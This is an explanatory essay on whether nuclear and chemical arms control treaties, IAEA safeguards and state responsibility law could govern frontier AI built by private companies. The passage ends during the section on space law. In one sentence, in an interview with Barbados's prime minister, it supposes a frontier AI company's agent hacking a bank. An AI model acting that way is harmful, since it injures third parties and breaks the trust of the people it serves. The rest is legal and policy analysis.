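# Treaties between states and frontier AI built by private companies

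## Arms control treaties, nuclear safeguards and the companies that build frontier AI

In arms control treaties, states accept limits on weapons, usually ones their own governments hold. The best-known treaties cap American and Russian missiles, bar the spread of nuclear weapons, or ban chemical weapons. As AI systems have grown more capable, people have begun to ask whether a similar treaty could cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among those who have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as a possible model. Such a treaty would be complicated because governments would sign it, but private companies build frontier AI.

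### How a treaty reaches a company

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out how treaties work. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", a "protocol" or an "accord" may be one. A state is a party to a treaty once it has consented to it and the treaty is in force for that state. Every other state is a non-party, and the treaty does not bind it. States usually consent by ratification, a formal act that follows signature and in many countries first needs a vote in the legislature. The European Union and some other international organisations can also join treaties, but there is no procedure by which a company such as Google could ratify a ban on chemical weapons.

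Normally, a treaty obliges the state, which then passes an implementing law that obliges companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, makes this step compulsory. Its Article VII, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are mostly companies.

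In the United States, many treaty provisions are "non-self-executing". According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, such provisions bind the country internationally, but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a statute. Congress passed one for the chemical weapons ban in 1998, making it a federal crime to use or possess a chemical weapon.

National courts decide how far such a statute reaches. In one American case, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the property of her husband's mistress. Federal prosecutors charged her under the 1998 act, and she pleaded guilty. The American Society of International Law reported that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2014 that the act did not apply to a "purely local" assault. The ruling narrowed the statute's reach over private people but did not change America's duties to the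 other parties to the treaty.

### Three models of arms control

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow bound the two governments and limited weapons they owned. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side inspected the other. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, at a plant belonging to Hercules, a private American contractor.

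The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and bombers that carry them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how each side checked the other's compliance. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, each side could make routine inspections, visit suspect sites at short notice, and station inspectors around the clock at certain facilities. Each also monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. New START, in force from 2011, dropped the permanent inspectors at missile factories and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges.

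Neither START treaty had a neutral arbiter. Disputes went to a joint commission of American and Russian officials, which decided by consensus, so the process depended on both sides taking part. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty was due to expire in 2026.

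The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has far more parties and divides them into two classes. Five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but must not transfer them to anyone else. All the other parties promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, including any plants owned by private utilities. The IAEA compares those declarations with evidence from its inspectors, cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that it carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

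The IAEA cannot punish states itself. Its inspectors report to a 35-country Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations, the board referred it to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. After negotiations, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the terms for a while, as IAEA reports confirmed, and then gradually stopped. Wasil takes the episode as evidence that enforcement often depends on what individual states, especially the great powers, want.

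The CWC applies the same rules to all 193 parties. They may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that had stocks had to destroy them. Chemicals for medicine, research and similar purposes remain legal, so the convention's inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs about 100 inspectors. A party that suspects another of breaking the rules can also request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notice and which the suspected state has no right to refuse.

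States again decide the punishment. When the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges as a member. Any harsher penalty had to come from the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria and had a veto.

### Who does the inspecting

These three models fit a wider pattern in arms control treaties. Researchers at a two-day event in April 2026 studied the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking that parties keep to the treaty) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted the inspectors into three types: officials of the parties themselves, staff of a new organisation that the treaty creates, and staff borrowed from an existing organisation.

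Inspectors came from an institution in 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties. In bilateral treaties the figure was 4.9%, because the two states nearly always inspect each other. If the comparison used the whole sample of 99 mechanisms, these percentages correspond to 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. These counts are small, and several of the mechanisms may come from a single treaty. The percentages also don't measure whether the inspections detected violations.

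Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because two governments can manage mutual visits, but hundreds of visits among many governments would be very hard to coordinate. They also suggest that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politics. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses promising not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance were in bilateral treaties.

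Some treaties have no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on its parties' word and on information they volunteer, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a weapons programme in secret until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States later rejected a proposed system of checks for the convention, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

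### Who builds frontier AI

In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the first assessment of AI by a global body of this kind. The panel (2026) reported that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Quartz, summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China in the same year, which is nearly the same ratio. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". The panel found an even narrower field among leading general-purpose models, almost all of which are developed by American and Chinese companies.

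The main American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, differ considerably in ownership. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded and have shareholders all over the world. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. When OpenAI took that form in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation that controls it held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic. In China, Alibaba is publicly traded, while DeepSeek, whose R1 model briefly matched the best American models in February 2025, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

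None of these is a government laboratory, though the state also plays a role. Quartz, citing the AI Index, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That gap overstates the American lead in total spending, because China's state-run investment funds, known as government guidance funds, have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

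Developers also depend heavily on other companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several steps in the supply chain where a single firm has 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs them. In both cloud computing and high-bandwidth memory, the three largest suppliers together hold more than 60% of the market.

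Data centres add more owners. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure. Its partners are OpenAI, the American software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. One company may therefore train a model on chips that a second designed and a third made, in a building that a fourth paid for, and the four may answer to different governments. The computing power is more concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%.

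Much of what a government would want to know about a frontier model stays inside the company that trained it. According to the UN panel, developers largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, although the law now requires some disclosures. The companies also make many of the decisions about safeguards, who gets access and when a model is too risky to release.

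A company loses much of its control over a model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can then run this "open-weight" model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how others use it or withdraw it from them.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on what companies may build. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva over two days in July 2026. GDN Online reported that the meeting was never meant to produce a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

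Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to the UN's own account, published by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that could not otherwise implement them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop the framework within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place.

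None of those elements settles whether the framework would be a treaty. Guterres has been more definite about autonomous weapons. The next day, he repeated to the Security Council his call for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" covering weapons that select and attack targets without human control. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said in the same speech that accountability must also extend to the companies that build AI systems, and he compared them with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

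In an interview, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and host of the Bridgetown summit, agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, and wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale. A government could set that condition in its contract with the company, without a treaty.

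Guterres's call is not binding. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so pressing it for nearly eleven of the twelve months would fall to his successor.

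## The argument that nuclear treaties do not fit privately built AI

Governments own nuclear weapons, and companies own frontier AI. Some people conclude that the nuclear treaties are the wrong model for AI. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Treaties bind the states that join them and do not bind companies.
2. Nuclear treaties work because states own and operate the things that the treaties limit.
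3. Companies own and operate frontier AI.
4. The nuclear model will therefore not carry over to frontier AI.

Critics of the nuclear model rarely make all four steps of this argument, and most put more weight on other objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of these works mention the dominance of private industry, usually alongside other differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, inspectors would struggle to check it, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists disagreement over the risk, the intangible nature of software, and the IAEA's alleged failure as the three main criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", and does not include private ownership.

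### Who makes the argument

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, perhaps all of them, while large companies do most AI development. He calls this "maybe one key disanalogy".

Scher said this while presenting a draft treaty, so he clearly doesn't think the difference rules one out. His treaty would ban the largest training runs and create an international body to monitor AI chips. Governments would apply it to companies by requiring anyone with more than about eight high-end chips, worth $200,000 to $300,000 in total, to report them. Scher expects most companies to obey, but he is less sure how one government could check that another had enforced the rule.

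Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, come closest to making the full argument. They list private-sector leadership among the features that AI has and nuclear weapons lack, pointing out that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They argue that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how behind advanced models, so companies would have strong incentives to find loopholes even under harsh restrictions.

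Those figures show who builds the models, not who can regulate the builders. Klyman and Piliero want governments to make companies assess a model's risks before release, and other countries to hold each state responsible for its commercial entities, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Both proposals would work only if states could control their companies.

Two other well-known critiques have little to do with ownership. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, in which a group of states controls materials that nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such material. They mention companies only in passing, arguing that firms profit by spreading their models widely, and that controlling a few leading firms won't achieve much if models slightly behind the best are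 good enough for most purposes. A government laboratory that published its models would create the same problem.

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that states can physically stop a bomb from being built by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and that software is much harder to contain. They do not discuss private ownership, but they prefer a model something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates what private companies sell.

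Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more worried about power. His *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. His earlier essay in Just Security, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, gives figures for the shift towards the private sector. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go to industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

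In 2021 Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. He now thinks the proposal's greatest problem may be that international organisations are badly suited to private participants, and often vehemently opposed to them. He doubts there will be much progress if the companies that dominate AI can't take part. He may well be right about negotiations, but the argument is less convincing for inspections, because IAEA inspectors visit electricity companies' reactors even though those companies have no vote at the agency.

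Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, makes a similar complaint about chemical weapons. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly sought a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Sofi compares these jobs to those of treaty inspectors, but notes that the people in them answer to a company's management. The OPCW has the expertise to review what they find, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations or internal red-teaming results.

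Sofi is right about the gap. But the OPCW has no independent power over chemical manufacturers either. Its inspectors can enter chemical plants because states have agreed to admit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent rule for testing AI models, but states could write one even though Anthropic is a private company.

### Ownership and control after 1945

The claim that states own what nuclear treaties limit is true of warheads and missiles. Under the INF and START treaties, each government could destroy its own weapons without persuading a private owner, although Soviet inspectors did monitor a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company.

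The claim is much weaker for IAEA safeguards, because companies own many of the civil plants that the agency inspects. The first planners did not intend this arrangement.

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international authority to control nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The report argued that inspection alone could not be relied on to police plants that national governments ran for their own purposes. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it.

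Hatz reports two accounts of the plan's failure. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear technology under public ownership. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it, though companies ran some of these plants as contractors. For the next eight years, American nuclear technology closely matched the misfit argument's description, because the state owned what a treaty would have limited. There was still no international control during those years, and the Soviet Union and Britain both tested their own bombs.

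President Dwight Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech. As Chesterman describes it, the new plan was to spread nuclear materials and expertise around the world for peaceful use, in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb. The earlier plan would have concentrated them in one international body. In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build, own and operate reactors under a licence from the Commission. Only the government could own the fuel until 1964, when Congress let companies own it too.

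The IAEA began work in 1957, so international safeguards and private nuclear power developed at about the same time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the agency's early guidelines applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

By 1967, commercial rivalry was affecting the NPT negotiations. The draft required safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would disrupt their companies' plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In its history of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation writes that the dispute was a serious obstacle to the treaty by late that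 year.

President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both offers helped persuade the main industrial countries to accept the treaty. Private ownership had complicated the bargaining, because governments spoke up for their own firms, but it did not prevent an agreement.

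### How material accounting works

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms for safeguards under the NPT. A state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. The rule does not distinguish between public and private owners.

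The state must keep a national system of accounting for the nuclear material. The system divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The state must ensure that each zone has records of its stock and of every change to it, and that these records are kept for at least five years. It must also report changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking.

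The central figure in the balance is "material unaccounted for", the difference between the stock in the books and the stock on the shelves:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the period with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 80. Its books should show 520. If the stocktaking finds 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error, so the IAEA has to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

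IAEA inspectors can use cameras and seals, read the plant's records, measure the material independently, obtain duplicate samples and test the plant's instruments. The agency must also make full use of the national system and avoid needless duplication. If an operator refused to let inspectors in, the IAEA would raise this with the state, which has promised to make effective inspection possible.

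The amount of inspection depends mainly on the material. For a reactor with more than a small quantity, the ceiling on routine visits is one-sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 inspector-days. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual ceiling is:

30 × √E inspector-days

E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium means its weight in kilograms. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year. The ceiling for this type of plant is never lower than 450 inspector-days a year.

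One clause suggests that some separation between the operator and the state can be useful. When the IAEA decides how much to inspect, it considers how effective the national accounting system is, including how far plant operators are "functionally independent" of it. The clause gives no reason, but the obvious one is that a government that audits a plant it runs is checking its own work.

### Private plants under safeguards

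Japan uses domestic law to apply its treaty obligations to private companies. Most of its power reactors belong to electric utilities with private shareholders, such as Kansai Electric. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), a 1957 law, since amended, allows only licensees to use nuclear material. To meet Japan's commitments to other countries, the law also requires licensees to account for their material, keep records, file reports and accept inspections. The Authority issues the licences, approves each operator's accounting rules and sends the operators' reports to the IAEA through the Foreign Ministry.

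In 2025, the Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 2,177 facilities and other locations with nuclear material, which filed 4,958 accounting reports. About three-quarters of the reports came from users with no more than 300 grams of uranium or 900 grams of thorium. National inspectors visited 127 places and spent 1,954 person-days there. They spent 717 of those days at the three facilities in the reprocessing category, where operators separate plutonium from used fuel, and 183 at the 58 power reactors.

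The Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-governmental foundation that gets most of its budget from the state, did more than nine-tenths of Japan's national inspection work, measured in person-days. The IAEA also makes its own checks, and in 2025 it visited Japanese sites 25 times to look for undeclared material or activities.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, was an investor-owned utility until 2012, when the state took a controlling stake after the accident. Its safeguards duties came with its licence, so they did not depend on who held its shares. By the end of 2014 the IAEA had re-verified all the nuclear material at the site except what remained in three damaged units, where radiation kept inspectors out.

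Japan shows that private ownership of nuclear facilities is compatible with routine international inspection, though it is a favourable example. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, calls Japan a "model state" for safeguards and says the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion" for the country every year since 2004. That conclusion means the agency found no sign of diverted material or of undeclared material and activities. But a government that wanted to hide a weapons programme could pressure its companies to help, and a national accounting system would not necessarily expose them.

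Urenco is a harder test because its business is closer to bomb-making. It enriches uranium, raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Slightly enriched uranium fuels reactors, and the same process taken much further produces material for a bomb. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. The British, Dutch and German governments supervise the company under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in 1970. Inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community, visit its Dutch and German plants, and Euratom's rules bind operators directly.

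Urenco is under treaty control even though some of its shareholders are private. But governments own two-thirds of its shares, so it is weaker evidence of how a treaty would work for a company like Meta or Anthropic.

The United States has private plants but gives the IAEA weaker rights over them. Johnson's offer became an agreement that took effect in December 1980. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Washington alone decides which plants are eligible, and the IAEA chooses among them. In 1981, the IAEA made its first choices, two working commercial reactors and one commercial fuel factory. By the end of 1984, it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for full inspection or for a lighter set of reporting duties. The agreement required the IAEA to take account of America's duty not to discriminate between similar companies.

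American operators' obligations come from national rules, much as Japanese operators' do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the eligible plants it licenses in *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), and the first entry is a reactor in Arkansas run by the company Entergy. Plants under the agreement must follow written accounting procedures, according to the NRC. Operators must also promptly report suspected losses to the NRC, which can penalise those that break its rules.

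In practice, the IAEA has inspected only about one in twenty of these plants. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* says that more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities have appeared on the list and that the IAEA has inspected 12 of them since 1980. Another NRC page puts the number inspected at 13, including six commercial power reactors.

The IAEA inspected only some of the eligible plants in the United States and Britain, partly because of cost. Inspecting all of them would have doubled its safeguards budget. The agency adopted Australia's proposal to concentrate on plants with advanced designs and those that mattered most in international competition. A sample was also enough because the United States was already known to have nuclear weapons, and the original purpose of the inspections was to reassure foreign competitors.

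The NPT does not oblige the United States or China, the two leaders in frontier AI, to accept safeguards. The United States has offered to let its nuclear plants be inspected, but it can remove a plant from the list of those open to inspection. This weaker arrangement may be the more relevant one for AI, since a strong AI treaty would need both governments to accept inspection as a duty. Reluctance to do so would be a problem even if the two governments owned every frontier model.

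### What survives of the argument

The ownership argument fails as a general rule, because private owners of nuclear facilities have been subject to safeguards for decades. Material accounting can reveal that plutonium has been removed from a plant, because less remains. But it might be a poor fit for AI, whether the developer is a company or a government laboratory, because someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

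AI companies do differ from nuclear utilities, mainly in what they sell. A utility sells electricity, and the plutonium in its used fuel is a by-product. At the end of 2025, Japan's power reactors held about 173 tonnes of it, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Safeguards require the utilities to account for this plutonium and let inspectors see it, but don't require them to sell less electricity. A frontier AI company sells access to the dangerous capability itself. A treaty that capped this capability would limit the company's main product, so companies would probably resist it far more than a treaty that only required records and inspections.

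Urenco also sells something dangerous, but it can stay on one side of a fairly clear line by supplying power stations with low-enriched uranium and never making bomb-grade material. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, where the system that helps a scientist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A company can train a model to refuse the terrorist, but they point out that such guardrails are cheap to remove.

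AI companies also know more about their technology, relative to governments, than the first nuclear companies did. When Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954, the government was licensing a technology that its own programme had created. It could set the conditions before companies had built businesses around their own reactors. With frontier AI, governments are trying to add controls after companies have already acquired products, customers and investors.

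Sofi argues that the companies best able to design workable rules also have the strongest motive to avoid any rule that would hold them back more than their rivals. He says that governments have no one with technical depth similar to that of the specialists these companies are hiring to study weapons risks. This is a serious weakness for any system built on national reporting. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample material themselves, but governments still depend largely on AI developers for evidence. A better-funded regulator could narrow that gap, and a licence could make disclosure compulsory.

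If states owned frontier AI, the parties signing a treaty would also own the technology it covers. Chesterman compares state ownership to Britain's takeover of the East India Company in 1858, but sees no appetite for such a confrontation at present.

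## When a state is responsible for what a company does

A government that can regulate a company is not automatically responsible for what the company does abroad. The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, drafts and codifies international law. Its articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2001. But courts treat most of them as customary international law, which comes from the general practice of states and binds states without their signing a treaty.

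Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. So if a company causes harm abroad, the injured state can argue either that the company's act was legally the act of its home state (attribution) or that the home state failed in its own duty to control the company (due diligence). Under the space treaties, the injured state can avoid much of this argument, and Klyman and Piliero have suggested copying those treaties for AI.

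### When a company's act counts as the state's own

Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. Organs include ministries, armies, courts and local governments, and the rank of the official who acts makes no difference. State ownership does not turn a company into an organ. The Commission's commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental authority. If the US government bought every share in OpenAI, it would gain a great deal of power over the company but would not automatically be responsible for everything the company's models did.

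Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have a legal power to exercise governmental authority, and only while they are using it. The commentary's examples are airlines that carry out immigration checks and private security firms that guard prisons. A company whose model decided visa applications under a statute might fall under Article 5 for those decisions, though not for its training runs.

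Article 8 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers people acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had used the same reasoning in 1980 about the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran. It held that they were not acting for Iran when they attacked, but that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

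Most disputes over AI companies would probably depend on what "control" means in Article 8. The ICJ set the test in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The Court held that even this did not make the contras' crimes acts of the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

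The Court kept to this test in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Bosnia wanted the Court to use the looser test of "overall control", which a UN criminal tribunal had adopted for organised armed groups in the *Tadić* case of 1999. The judges refused and required proof that Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation in which violations occurred. They did not find it, although Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army.

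An ordinary AI company has much weaker ties to its government than the contras had to Washington. Contracts, subsidies and safety rules give a government general influence over a company, which was not enough to make the state responsible in either case. The same test would apply to a Chinese developer with state investors. A state that accused China of using the company to break into its networks would need evidence about that particular operation, and such evidence is usually secret.

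Attribution is simpler when a government uses the model itself. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats this as a question about the state's own conduct, and also covers what the state owed during development and purchasing. If an army attacked with a model it had bought, Article 4 would attribute the attack to the state without proof that the state controlled the developer.

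### Due diligence

Serbia still lost part of the genocide case, because it had promised in the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide and the Court found that it had not tried to. Such a duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps against certain harms by others. The state breaks the duty by failing to take those steps, not merely because the harm happens.

The rule on state responsibility for private companies goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. In 1941, a tribunal set up by Canada and the United States held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the injury is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible for the privately owned smelter and limited the smelter's emissions.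 Canada had agreed to the arbitration and to pay for earlier damage, so the case is a weaker precedent against a government that denies it owes anything.

In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ put more weight on knowledge. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

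*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, concerned a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The Court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. It added that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. The Court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by failing to notify and consult properly before authorising the mill. It also found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, and it awarded Argentina no compensation.

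The fullest account of a state's responsibility for a company comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a sponsoring state before it can mine the seabed beyond national waters. Nauru, a small Pacific state, sponsored one such company and feared it could not afford to pay for an accident. It prompted the International Seabed Authority to request an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg.

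The Chamber answered in February 2011. A sponsor must "ensure" that its company follows the rules, which the judges read as a duty to use adequate means and do its utmost, without guaranteeing the result. A contract with the company is not enough. The state needs laws, and officials who enforce them. The standard is higher for riskier activities, and it can rise over time, so that precautions a government once thought sufficient may fall short as scientific knowledge improves. Poor states owe the same care as rich ones, because otherwise companies would register with "sponsoring States of convenience". (Companies may still try to change sponsors, and they have duties of their own under their mining contracts.)

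The opinion also leaves a gap in compensation. A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its duties and the failure caused the damage. If the state met its duties and the company cannot pay, the victim may get nothing. The Chamber suggested a trust fund to cover such cases.

In July 2025 the ICJ applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases, most of which come from private activity. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* says the Court read the Paris Agreement as requiring states to take due care over their domestic measures, including those covering private actors. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes a passage saying that a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. The Court saw no need to attribute those emissions to the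 state, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate.

This reasoning would suit AI well, since a government could break its duty by leaving a dangerous developer unregulated. But the climate opinion is advisory, and it rests on treaties and decades of agreed science about the harm, neither of which exists for AI. The nearest existing duty concerns cyberattacks, and its status is uncertain. In *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, Okwori (2026) writes that states now commonly accept cyberattacks as among the harms to be prevented, but that Israel, Canada and Britain still regard the duty as voluntary. Okwori argues that preventing cyber harm must include a duty to monitor networks, but acknowledges that this raises problems about privacy and about what poorer states can manage.

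### Private companies in space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. The telephone company AT&T had a satellite, Telstar, in orbit in 1962. The compromise became Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

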